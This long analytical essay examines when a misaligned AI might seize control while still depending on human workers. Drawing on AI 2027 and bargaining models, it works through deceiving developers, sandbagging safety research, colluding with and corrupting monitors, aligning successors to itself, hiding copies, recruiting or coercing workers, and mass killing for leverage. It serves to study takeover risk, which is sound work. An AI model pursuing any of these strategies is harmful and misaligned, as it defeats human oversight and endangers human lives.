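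An AI with near-term goals might care only about finishing its current task or scoring well on it, so it would have little reason to spend years pretending to be aligned. It could still do harm by seizing whatever raised its score. Agent-3 is something like this. It misleads its developers while doing its tasks, but AI 2027 describes it as "keeping its head down" and not thinking about its long-term aims. Such systems are probably less dangerous as plotters, and people are more likely to catch them.

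Training gives Agent-4 mostly practical drives, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly and not wasting computing power. Agent-4 also develops a desire for knowledge and power. It starts to plan for the long term when it has to choose a goal for Agent-5. It can't decide which of its preferences are its real ones, so it builds Agent-5 to accumulate power and remove threats on its behalf, and leaves the details for later.

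A misaligned AI is more likely to be patient than to have the particular goals that the scenario gives its AIs, because many other open-ended goals would also give an AI reason to wait. But predicting patience is still a guess about what training produces, and a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be patient.

### Gaining more by staying inside

Agent-4 never tries to escape from its company, although people who write about misaligned AI have often assumed that such an AI would try this first. Lifland credited this part of the plot to Kokotajlo and explained the reasoning on the AXRP podcast.

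An escaped AI would need computing power, and the leading companies control most of the suitable chips. It could not take over many of the rest without someone noticing. Meanwhile, the AIs still inside the companies would keep improving and overtake it. The further it spread, the more likely someone would be to find it, and people would then unite against it.

Inside the company, the AI's influence grows because people want its help. Staff first ask it for strategic advice and within months may leave nearly all strategic decisions to it. Senior officials see others getting more done with it and feel they have to use it too. Filan, the interviewer, described the AI's choice as one between freedom outside the company and resources inside it. Lifland thought this left out the main attraction of staying, which is that an AI trusted by the company and then the government can direct the most powerful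 people in the world.

He allowed for some exceptions. An AI might already be capable enough to win after escaping, or it might find a country that had plenty of chips and was willing to host it. He thought an AI would have the strongest reason to escape if it couldn't pass its goals on to the next model, because it would lose its position whether or not it escaped.

An AI could also do both, working loyally in its data centre while hiding copies elsewhere as insurance. But a hidden copy, if found, would be much stronger evidence against it than anything OpenBrain's safety team had. Whether the copies are worth the risk depends on how likely the AI thinks a shutdown is.

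The longer the AI waits, the less it gains by waiting further. In December 2027 people could probably still unplug Agent-5, so it has a lot to gain from waiting. By late 2029 it has captured the institutions and merged with its only rival. Another six months might then raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which is worth the delay only if the AI loses almost nothing by waiting. The prospect of a stronger position is therefore a good explanation for why the AI doesn't act in 2028, but a weaker one for why it is still waiting in early 2030.

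Waiting could also leave an AI worse off than acting early, because researchers might learn to read its reasoning reliably in the meantime. In AI 2027, Agent-4 guards against this by deliberately doing poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

### The side that is losing ground

If an AI grows stronger by waiting, people become weaker by comparison. Political scientists have long studied how a weakening side tends to act, and Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies their bargaining model of war to this case.

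Two sides, A and B, are dividing a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. If A's chance of winning is *p*, A expects to get *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Those amounts add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal leaves an extra *d* to share. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. If they fight anyway, either they disagree about who would win or they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

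An expected shift in power destroys that trust. In an invented example, people have a 90 per cent chance of beating the AI this year and a 10 per cent chance next year. There is one pot to divide each year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both years' pots, and the winner would keep the rest.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 pots to people. To keep the peace, the AI could offer them all of this year's pot. But next year it would accept no less than it could expect from a war then, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 pots, leaving people at most 0.28. Even with the AI's best offer, peace is worth at most 1.28 pots to people, so they do better to fight today.

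Both sides would prefer an enforceable deal to war. If people received 1.6 pots over the two years and the AI received 0.4, both would get more than they expect from war, which is 1.44 for people and 0.16 for the AI. The deal fails because nothing can make the AI keep it next year.

Wars that a declining side starts for this reason are called preventive. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and, according to some historians, Germany's decision for war in 1914, when it feared Russia's growing strength. The rising side may also see the attack coming and strike first. Goldstein expects shifts in power between people and AI to be unusually dangerous because AI abilities can increase suddenly and AI can speed up its own improvement. When power shifts gradually, rational rivals may still be able to avoid war by bargaining.

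Mohseni reaches a similar result in a two-period model in which people can halt the transition to a more independent AI. They halt it if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. If the AI could commit in advance to a later split, people would never halt a transition that could benefit both sides. But the commitment would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces it.

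*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a related problem between states. Other countries might doubt American promises of restraint because the United States would gain so much by breaking them once AI had given it overwhelming power. They might also worry that this power would change its intentions. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to an AI that can redesign itself.

If the AI's position will improve with time, it has a reason to wait, but people have a reason to stop it now. It can grow in peace only if people don't recognise the conflict or can't act on it together. In AI 2027, deception keeps people from recognising the conflict, and the race with China keeps them from acting together. Goldstein adds that people may not see AIs as parties to bargain with, because they assume AIs will always be docile.

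An AI might also hide its strength. In Mohseni's model, people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and concealment is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including the friendly ones, so concealment doesn't prove that an AI is hostile. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain's committee fears losing to China more than it fears a capable AI, so Agent-5 shows off its abilities and hides only its goals.

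Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger AIs to a person stepping on an ant-hill, who has too little to lose for bargaining theory to be of interest. In December 2027, Agent-5 is far beyond human ability, but it depends on human labour and runs on machines that people can unplug. Goldstein's model therefore probably fits that winter better than it fits 2029.

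### Why people would build the robots

A forward-looking population would refuse to build the machines that end its bargaining power, but in AI 2027 nobody can refuse on everyone's behalf. Each government fears the other's factories, investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs need work.

Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. This holds however much the AI depends on what they sell. Suppliers have leverage only if they act together or control something the AI can't get elsewhere. Construction workers in rival economic zones are easy to replace, but chip-makers may not be. In AI 2027, the Taiwanese firm TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips in the summer of 2027. A group that controlled a stage of production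 like this could demand a great deal or stop the build-up, so the assumption that people will build the robots is weaker there.

The AI also benefits from the new machines only if it controls them. Robots that ran on a competitor's software, or that people could reliably override, would strengthen its opponents. Agent-5 avoids the problem by designing the robots and planning the zones itself.

Trade might do more than postpone the conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, including the rights to make contracts and own property. They argue that trade creates immense value over the long run while violence destroys it, so an AI that could buy what it wanted would have less reason to take it. They do not claim that these rights would prevent every possible catastrophe, and Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing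 from people.

Mohseni himself objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops depending on people. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most a share 1 − θ of resources in exchange for their cooperation, which is zero at θ = 1. As historical support, he notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Trade can explain why Agent-5 pays its workers so well in 2028, but it does not protect them in 2030.

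Mohseni also considers a reply to this, taken from Matthew Barnett, that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but only where the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. In the race ending it can't, because by 2030 the only land left is where people live.

### Exposure

Agent-4 nearly fails. If two committee members had changed their votes in October 2027, it would have been replaced, as it is in the slowdown ending, and waiting quietly would have gained it nothing.

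After the vote, the AI's risk of being caught falls quickly. By November 2027, Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 monitor Agent-5, but the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring.

Mohseni offers a small model of AIs monitoring other AIs. Aligned AIs leave a share *x* of their resources to people, and misaligned AIs keep everything. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. AIs spread in proportion to what they keep, so misaligned AIs can spread through an aligned population if σ*q* is less than *x*. But if the monitors come from the same population, *q* falls as misaligned AIs become more common.

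Suppose aligned AIs give up a tenth of their resources, an uncorrupted set of monitors catches half of the misaligned ones, and a caught AI loses everything. The tipping point is then a misaligned share of 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 80 per cent. Misaligned AIs die out if they start below it and take over if they start above it. Companies choose which AIs to run, so real AIs may not spread like this. Still, the model shows how the risk of exposure can be high at first and then collapse. An AI that expected this would be most tempted to attempt an early takeover while the risk of exposure was high, which is also when the attempt would be most likely to fail.

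### Replacement by a successor

Even an AI that nobody suspects can lose its position, because companies replace their models. In AI 2027, Agent-4 is the leading model for only about two months before Agent-5 replaces it. Agent-4 can wait because it designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4.

Without that ability, an AI is in a position like the one Goldstein describes for people. It is losing ground to the next model, so it has a reason to act while it can. If being replaced means it gets nothing it wants, even a poor chance of success may look better than waiting.

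It is not clear that an AI could align its successor when its developers had failed to align it. This doubt also appears in the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal for paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that the two alignment problems are probably related. He answered mainly that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much thinking, adjusted for quality, into aligning the next model as human researchers could, and slows some other research to gain time. He added that copying existing goals may be easier than instilling new ones, or that training similar systems in similar ways may produce similar goals without anyone trying.

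Filan pointed out a problem with that last possibility: if an AI values its own power, a successor with "the same" goal will value the successor's power and may have no use for its predecessor. Agent-4 avoids this problem by making Agent-5's goal refer to Agent-4. An AI that couldn't do this would gain little from having a similar successor.

A goal is also less likely to survive as the number of handovers grows. If each handover has an 80 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the goal has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two handovers and about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten. The race ending has two handovers, from Agent-4 to Agent-5 and from Agent-5 to Consensus-1. A longer wait would probably involve more handovers if people controlled their timing, but it need not if the AI controlled it.

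Instead of attempting a takeover or letting itself be replaced, a misaligned AI might make a deal with its developer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author, imagines a company in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering and is preparing a stronger model. The safety team can't tell whether the current model is plotting against the company. If it is, it may be too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over and may have no other good options, so the company could pay it to confess and help. An AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse.

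Such a deal brings back the commitment problem, but now the AI has to trust the company to keep its promise, even though the company could simply delete it once it has confessed. An AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the one before may be easier to satisfy, since it could prefer a small guaranteed share to a slim chance at everything. If developers can make credible offers, an AI's inability to shape its successor gives it a reason to come forward as well as a reason to attempt a takeover.

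### Several AIs at once

Competition between AIs could make waiting better or worse. If three companies have models of similar strength, an AI that stays inside its company may win the trust of only part of the government. Lifland told AXRP that he suspected one AI would still win out, though he wasn't sure. But escaping also looks worse under competition, because people can switch to another company's AI and use it to search for the escaped one.

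Whether a misaligned AI should wait depends heavily on whether the other AIs are aligned. If they are, and they can prove that it isn't, Lifland thought it might have to escape at once and do its best outside. If they can't prove it, the AI might gain more by staying in place and bargaining later for part of what it wants.

A misaligned AI may also be in danger from a misaligned rival that is catching up. If it has a two-month lead, its advantage over people may grow while its advantage over the rival shrinks. In AI 2027 this doesn't lead to a strike, because Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI agree to support each other and then design a common successor. According to AI 2027, neither could easily cheat, because as the successor takes over each country's hardware, a side that broke the agreement would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that was already loyal to the treaty. This would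 solve the commitment problem that people and the AI can't solve. Lifland was less certain about the general case. He thought several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, but that it would depend on how similar their goals were.

Filan, crediting an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, gave a reason why even the strongest AI might hold back. If AIs always expect better AIs to follow, they may not want to set a precedent for killing obsolete owners and taking their property, since they will one day be obsolete themselves. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so some AI might expect never to be surpassed. Filan thought reaching those limits could take a very long time. Assadi's argument is most persuasive if progress is slow and many AIs trade with one another. It is much weaker in a scenario where one AI outpaces everyone within a year and then merges with its only rival.

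### What observed behaviour shows about patience

Real AI systems have already acted against their developers' wishes. AI 2027 cites a documented OpenAI training run in which models hacked the grading system to get higher scores. OpenAI's researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning.

An AI that wants only a higher score on a test has no goals beyond that test, so it doesn't need a power station next year or a loyal successor. Like other AIs with the near-term goals described earlier, it misbehaves by taking what it wants as soon as it can, whether or not anyone will notice afterwards.

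That is weak evidence about a patient superintelligence, mostly because an AI waiting for a safe moment would not give itself away for a better score. A list of such cases would therefore look much the same whether patient AIs were common, rare or non-existent. The models were also far weaker than Agent-5 and had no realistic chance of taking over anything, so their behaviour cannot show what they would do if they had one. A later model, trained differently, might also have goals that reach much further.

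Evidence that AIs can conceal their abilities is more directly relevant to whether one would wait. Mohseni notes that researchers can already get language models to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. A waiting AI would have to do this without being asked and keep it up for years.

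## Taking control while still dependent on human workers

An AI that needs human workers to keep it running could still take control of them. Human rulers similarly depend on the people they govern for work that few rulers could do themselves, such as repairing electrical transformers.

An AI without robots might take control in roughly three ways. People might give it authority because it makes better decisions than they do. It might rule them and pay or force them to work. Or it might kill a great many people while keeping enough alive to run its machines. These can overlap, and AI 2027 combines the handover of authority with very high wages. They differ most in how many people see something to resist, from almost nobody after a quiet handover to everyone after a massacre.

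### Giving authority away

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AIs will probably end up running much of the economy without doing anything hostile, because people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". MIRI tries to persuade humanity to stop building ever more powerful AI, and the essay is part of a series in which individual authors give their own views.

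People already hand control of systems to AI on a small scale. In 2016 Google used AI from DeepMind, its research subsidiary, to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Once a company has a saving like that, it plans around it, and going back looks like a loss. Companies now routinely let their models write and run code, often with little supervision, although safety researchers used to debate how strictly companies would isolate a powerful model, and some imagined a single text channel watched by trusted staff. Businesses connect models to whatever tools and databases they have, and they tend to choose the best model they can afford. So if some future AI is capable enough to threaten everyone, it will probably be running many important systems by then.

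MIRI illustrates the pressure to supervise AIs less with an example of two investment firms that use equally good trading AIs. One has a team that tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it. The other just follows the recommendations, so it makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and much more money. An AI is also most valuable for problems that are too complicated for people to follow, so its best plans will be the hardest to check.

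The example assumes that the AI's trades are reliably better. If they weren't, the second firm might go bankrupt first. In fields like aviation, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people, regulators can also impose the same checks on every competitor. But a misaligned AI that was waiting for a better moment would be reliable too, so a firm or government that judged it by results would find fewer and fewer reasons to keep checking.

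In principle, people could take the authority back by shutting the AI down. MIRI calls this a "fabricated option", because it is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down an AI that hospitals and power grids relied on would be far more disruptive. If a hospital saved 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, switching the AI off would mean 100 more deaths a week. A shutdown would also require people to agree about a threat that many of them didn't believe in.

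How much people lose by shutting down an AI also depends on whether they have another to use instead. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. When tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy, and most of OpenBrain's computing power later goes to a competitor whose model looks more trustworthy. Earlier, a different company withdraws its model from the market after the model's software update kills four hospital patients.

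These events are fictional, but a government loses less by switching off an AI if it has another that is almost as good. This helps only if the other AI is trustworthy.

Control can pass to an AI without any robots. An engineer at a power station would keep the same employer, wage and tasks, but an AI would now make the decisions, and she might have no way of knowing.

### Recruiting people without having a body

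If people became suspicious, or the company replaced its model, an AI might have to recruit its own helpers. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers whether AIs that exist only on computers could do this and defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

He deliberately assumes only that AIs can do whatever a person working remotely can do, so their advantage comes from numbers rather than superintelligence. He supposes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more.

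Cold Takes acknowledges that people could unplug the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one place safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could officially rent or own it, so the authorities might struggle to tell it from an ordinary business. The AIs could recruit these allies with money, lies or threats, or by honestly promising to treat them well once AIs were in charge. The AIs could also make a deal with a government, or pretend to be working for a company while using its servers for themselves. If enough people and weapons protected the headquarters, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states.

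Karnofsky makes a good case that an AI needs no body to begin acquiring power. But his AIs soon use the headquarters to build factories, robots and military equipment. He also stipulates that AIs across the world coordinate against people, which sets aside the possibility that some would report the others. And until his AIs had their own industry, they would need people to supply them with chips and electricity. Most of those people would be ordinary workers who thought they were serving a paying customer.

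In the AI Futures Project scenario, copies of Agent-4 survive the American shutdown. Agent-4 wants more than a rented building, so it contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that they have some reason to distrust it, but says they have more reason to distrust the US government.

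America and China have other strong AIs, so they lose little by rejecting Agent-4. Most countries have none and fear that America will leave them behind. A country that agreed to run Agent-4 would give it computing power, access to powerful officials and perhaps a way into its infrastructure and weapons. It would also give Agent-4 a workforce, since people already run the country's power stations and ports.

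### Skilled work from unskilled people

Once an AI has people to direct, it still has to turn its knowledge into physical work. With the glasses of AI 2027, or the cameras and earpieces from the debate between Cotra and Lee, replacing a worn bearing in a pump might go like this:

1. The worker wears a camera and a microphone, so the AI receives pictures of what she is looking at and the sound of the pump.
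2. The AI compares these with the pump's drawings, its sensor readings and records of similar faults, and works out which part has failed.
3. It breaks the repair into movements that need no training. It might tell her to close the red valve and wait, or use the glasses to highlight the next bolt to loosen.
4. It checks the result through the camera and corrects any mistake before she continues.
5. It records what happened, so that the next worker with the same fault, perhaps on another continent, gets slightly better instructions.

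An engineer could guide a novice in the same way over a video call, but engineers are scarce and each can follow only one job at a time. With Karnofsky's 300 million copies, an AI could assign ten copies to each of 30 million workers. It could also coordinate those workers so that each part arrived when somebody needed it.

This should work best for jobs that are difficult because of what the worker has to know, and less well for jobs that require manual skill. Lee, in his debate with Cotra, stressed how many touch sensors a human hand has and how precisely it moves. A camera doesn't transmit what a fingertip feels, so the AI would have to ask the worker whether a bolt was sticking. Even with perfect instructions, someone who had never welded would weld badly for a while.

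The AI also has to know what to tell people through an earpiece, and it can't pass on tacit knowledge it hasn't yet learned. Some emergencies leave no time for instructions. Still, many workers who started with no skills would soon learn some by doing the work.

Robots have nearly the opposite problem. Cotra suspects that poor control software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do, although Lee has doubts about the bodies too. He pointed out that many tasks still need a person for the last step, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. An AI with enough willing people could get this work done without solving these robotics problems. This helps explain why Lee expects a gap of a decade or longer between a society where AI directs people through earpieces and one where robots have fully replaced them.

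Lee doesn't think people would put up with such a society, or at least hopes they wouldn't. His doubt is more convincing if the AI rules openly and people know what they are accepting. Some warehouse staff already take instructions item by item through headsets, and delivery drivers follow routes that software chooses, without being asked whether machines should run society. In AI 2027, the workers in the special economic zones have no reason to think they are working for anyone but their own side.

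### Wages and threats

The number of workers an AI needs would strongly affect how it could keep them at work. In a debate with Lee, Cotra said it matters whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides might be enough to support a takeover.

Simple arithmetic supports her. Paying 3,000 people a million dollars a year each would cost $3 billion, which a single large company could afford. Paying 30 million people the same would cost $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. The workers would also want to spend the money, so factories that could have been making robots would have to make houses and cars for them. Paying ordinary wages would cost much less, and many people might accept them if AI had taken most other jobs.

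An AI that forced people to work would need guards, and until there are capable robots, many of them would be human. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders or change sides, which is why dictators work to keep them loyal. An AI might need fewer of them, because the cameras it uses to instruct workers also record everything they do, and software can monitor every camera at once. Armed drones would also help. Threatening workers from the air is easier than doing their work, so an AI might be able to force people to work some years before it could replace them.

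Threats are least useful for careful, skilled work. It is easier to frighten someone into digging a trench than to frighten a technician into looking for a slight fault and reporting it honestly, and making chips requires a lot of that attention. An AI that depended on a chip industry would probably do better with workers who were well paid and believed in the job, so it would have a practical reason to hide its power even from people who couldn't remove it.

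### What workers could still withhold

As long as an AI depends on people, they can harm it by stopping work. How soon the harm occurs depends on who stops. Power workers and fuel drivers could affect a typical data centre within days. If chip technicians walked out, the AI could keep using its existing chips for years, but the technicians might be very hard to replace.

People can also withhold what they know. Another scenario follows the spread of AI and robots to 2040 without any AI plotting against humanity. In the early 2030s, some companies dismiss large numbers of staff, then discover too late that someone had essential knowledge, and they can't tell who. Other companies develop AI systems to identify the people they need, and staff resist in many small ways. An AI that ruled through human workers would have the same trouble working out which of them it could do without.

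Workers lose much of this leverage when an AI directs their labour. A trained electrician is hard to replace, but if most of the other workers stayed, an AI could find a replacement in an afternoon for someone who only follows instructions from an earpiece. That person might not know what they were building, because the AI only has to tell them the next step.

Workers like her could still stop the AI if enough of them stopped work together, but each has little to gain by joining. Suppose a million workers could free themselves from the AI if at least 600,000 went on strike. One worker's choice changes the outcome only if exactly 599,999 others join. If she thinks every turnout from 500,000 to 700,000 is equally likely, the chance of this is about 1 in 200,000. Even if she values freedom at a thousand years' wages, joining is worth only about two days' pay to her, and she could lose her job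 for it. In a workforce of 1,000 with the same proportions, her chance of deciding the outcome is about 1 in 200, and joining is worth five years' pay. A small workforce is therefore easier to organise, but also cheaper to bribe.

People do sometimes strike in large numbers, so the calculation leaves a lot out. Unions support their members, colleagues put pressure on one another, and some people join because they think striking is right. But strikers need to communicate. An AI that ran the phone networks and wrote much of the news could identify organisers early, offer them better jobs and tell everyone else that the strike was failing. Strikes also hurt bystanders, since power workers trying to shut down a data centre might cut off a hospital too. MIRI expects organised opposition to appear whenever a shutdown would kill people and cost billions of dollars.

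One person can commit sabotage without organising others. The AI could respond as careful companies do, by inspecting work, keeping spares and not relying on any single site. Saboteurs might still slow robot construction considerably without ever being able to remove the AI.

People are unlikely to try any of this while they think the AI is on their side. In AI 2027, the workers of 2028 may have more power over Agent-5 than anyone will have later, but they have no reason to use it and earn high wages by cooperating.

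### Killing many people but not all

An AI might try to kill most of the people who could resist it. Lifland raised this on AXRP as a possible exception to his view that an AI does better by staying inside its company. Before it was self-sufficient, the AI could kill a large number of people with a disease, then make deals with the survivors. In a version he recalled from another scenario, the AI has a vaccine and gives it only to countries that agree to help.

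An AI making this kind of threat needs few guards, because people rely on it for protection, but mass killing would leave it without many of the workers it needs. Suppose nine out of ten people die at random, and some step in making chips depends on a team of five specialists. The chance that all five die is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. If the supply chain depends on a thousand such teams, about 590 of them lose every member, even though some 800 million people survive. Protecting chosen countries would save more of the specialists, but the AI would need the governments of all the main chip-making countries to agree at once. It could direct unskilled survivors to do some of the missing work, but only where it already knew what the dead specialists had known.

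The survivors would also need farmers, doctors and builders, so the AI would have to keep many more people alive than worked for it directly. All of them would know what it had done. The objections to a shutdown that make one so unlikely after a quiet handover would carry much less weight. A government with nuclear weapons might decide it had little left to lose. The AI would depend on people's fear outweighing their anger until it could replace them.

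An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might still choose to take control while it depended on human workers rather than do nothing. A lack of robots would make the takeover much riskier, but not impossible.

### Whether control or robots come first

AI 2027 and the online scenario that runs to 2040 put these events in opposite orders.

| Scenario | When people lose control | Who does the physical work then | When robots can replace people | What happens to people |
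|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | About the end of 2027 | People, some of them directed by the AI from 2028 | Probably late 2029 | Most live comfortably until the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 |
| Gradual scenario to 2040 | No single date; AIs make nearly all important decisions by about 2040 | Mostly robots | From about 2034 for most manual trades | Most survive, with great differences in wealth; some governments starve or abuse their populations |

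In the gradual scenario, companies ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, and by 2034 robots can in principle do construction, plumbing and electrical repairs. People still own the machines and can give them orders. They gradually lose control because AIs make decisions faster and better, and the owners, whose wealth keeps growing, stop following what is happening. MIRI describes the same handover, but in the gradual scenario no AI aims to exploit it.

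In AI 2027, people lose control about two years before robots can replace them. In the gradual scenario, they lose it some years after robots can replace them. Both scenarios are invented, so they aren't evidence about which order is more likely. In both, AIs gain authority because people defer to them, which can happen whether or not robots can do physical work such as repairs.

Robots do change what happens to people in the gradual scenario. Once drones and surveillance have removed the threat of rebellion, some rulers neither need nor fear their populations. In North Korea, people lose their leverage over their human rulers, and the government lets a large part of the population starve while keeping about ten thousand officials to oversee an economy of machines.

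### Why takeover and extinction get different odds

People who give one probability for an AI disaster often run two questions together: whether an AI will take control, and whether it will then kill everyone. The definition of defeat in Cold Takes covers killing, enslaving and containing people, so someone could accept the whole essay and still think extinction unlikely. Leaving aside an AI that killed everyone without caring whether it survived, the two are related by a simple product:

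chance of extinction = chance of takeover × chance that a takeover leads to extinction

Lifland's figure of below 50 per cent, from his AXRP interview, is an estimate of the second factor, which is what a misaligned AI would do to people if it won. It has no bearing on how likely the AI is to win.

The two factors also depend on different things. The chance of takeover depends on how much authority people give away, how well they can check what the AI is doing, and whether they have another AI to switch to. The chance that everyone then dies depends on what the AI wants and whether it can manage without workers. If the AI wants to survive, the second factor should be close to zero while it still needs people, even if it controls them completely. It could still kill large numbers of people during that time if it spared a workforce, which would count as takeover but not extinction.

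A forecaster might put the chance of takeover at 30 per cent and think that, out of every ten takeovers, four would eventually kill everyone, two would kill a large share of humanity and four would kill few people or none. These invented numbers give a 12 per cent chance of extinction, a 6 per cent chance of mass death short of extinction, and a 12 per cent chance that nearly everyone lives on under an AI they can't remove. If someone asked her only about extinction, she would say 12 per cent and leave out the 18 per cent chance of a takeover that doesn't kill everyone.

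## How late capable robots could be

An AI can do without human workers only once machines can do their jobs. Forecasts of when that will happen range from about a year after superintelligence arrives to never, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficiency under her full definition might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought that if a plague killed all humans in the first quarter of 2036, the AIs could probably keep growing for centuries.

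Lee used the same definition in their debate. He gave self-sufficiency less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. He also thought there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Kokotajlo forecast a robot economy, which might still employ some people, and he counts the time from the arrival of superintelligence. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, asked him how much lobbying, regulation and ordinary human slowness would delay the build-up. "Enormously", he said, which is why it takes "a whole year" in AI 2027. Someone who thought superintelligence was almost fifty years away could accept his one-year figure and still agree with Lee's median.

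Cotra's estimate of the length of the build-up is close to Kokotajlo's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best human experts at any job done from a computer. She thought such AIs could use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two might be running the factories, repairs and supply of raw materials needed to make more AI. She was very unsure how hard the physical part would be.

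Lee disagrees with both of them about that part. According to Cotra, Lee wrote before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expects AI to still lack capable robot bodies then.

### Software, bodies and numbers

Capable robots could be late because their control software or their bodies aren't good enough, or because there are too few of them where the work is.

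Control software has to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements, and handle problems such as a dented box or a stuck bolt. Many developers now train a single model to turn images and instructions into movements. Robots are still weak at long, complicated tasks, so developers are combining these models with others that predict how a scene will change, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

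Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of hands at work. Tesla has this problem with Optimus, its humanoid robot. Millions of Tesla's cars send back driving data, but Optimus has no such fleet, Elon Musk explained on an October 2026 earnings call (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*). Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise a wide range of tasks. If 20,000 robots practised for twenty hours a day, they would collect 12 million hours (nearly 1,400 years) of experience in a month.

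Superintelligence would probably help most here. Kokotajlo assumes that it would need no more data than a person does to learn a job, so it could steer an Optimus from a data centre and learn to weld about as quickly as a good apprentice. It would still need some physical practice, because simulations don't capture everything about how materials stick, bend and slip. This practice might take weeks, and every other robot could then use what one had learned.

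Even with perfect software, a robot needs a body that can do the work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has written an essay on how much human dexterity depends on touch. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier took Brooks's argument to be that robots lack the sensors to record what human fingers feel, so developers can't yet collect the right training data. Lee recalled another point, that a humanoid robot can fall over and injure somebody if it makes a mistake.

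Collier had also seen a reply to Brooks, which argued that driverless cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for cameras being worse than human eyes, and that a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. The comparison is better for reaching than for gripping, because a car mostly needs to know where things are, while a hand also has to control how hard it presses.

Some of the missing sensors may already exist. The newest robot from Figure AI, an American company, has fingertips that detect a force of three grams, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). Making such fingertips survive a year of factory work is harder. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027, and Musk cited hands, durability and AI as the reasons (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says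 hands still a problem*, 2026). He said it would make no sense to sell a robot that failed after a few weeks (Playtech, *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*, 2026), a problem very similar to Lee's example of the elbow motor that wears out in a week.

A superintelligence could probably design a better hand quickly, but it would need time to test how long the hand lasts. Suppose its robots need to work for three years on average between serious failures. If a robot were equally likely to fail at any age, nine robot-years without a serious failure would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, and a thousand robots could accumulate them in a little over three days. But gears wear, seals dry out and cables fray, so a joint that almost never fails in its first month might fail often in its third year. Running the joint day and night under extra load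 might shorten the test from three years to several months, but not to three days.

Kokotajlo thinks that making millions of good robots will delay a superintelligence more than learning to control them will. 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest one limits output. The finished robots also have to reach the mines, cable ducts and power stations where people now work. A superintelligence could simplify the parts and coordinate the suppliers, but people or machines would still have to pour foundations, ship ore and build the machine tools.

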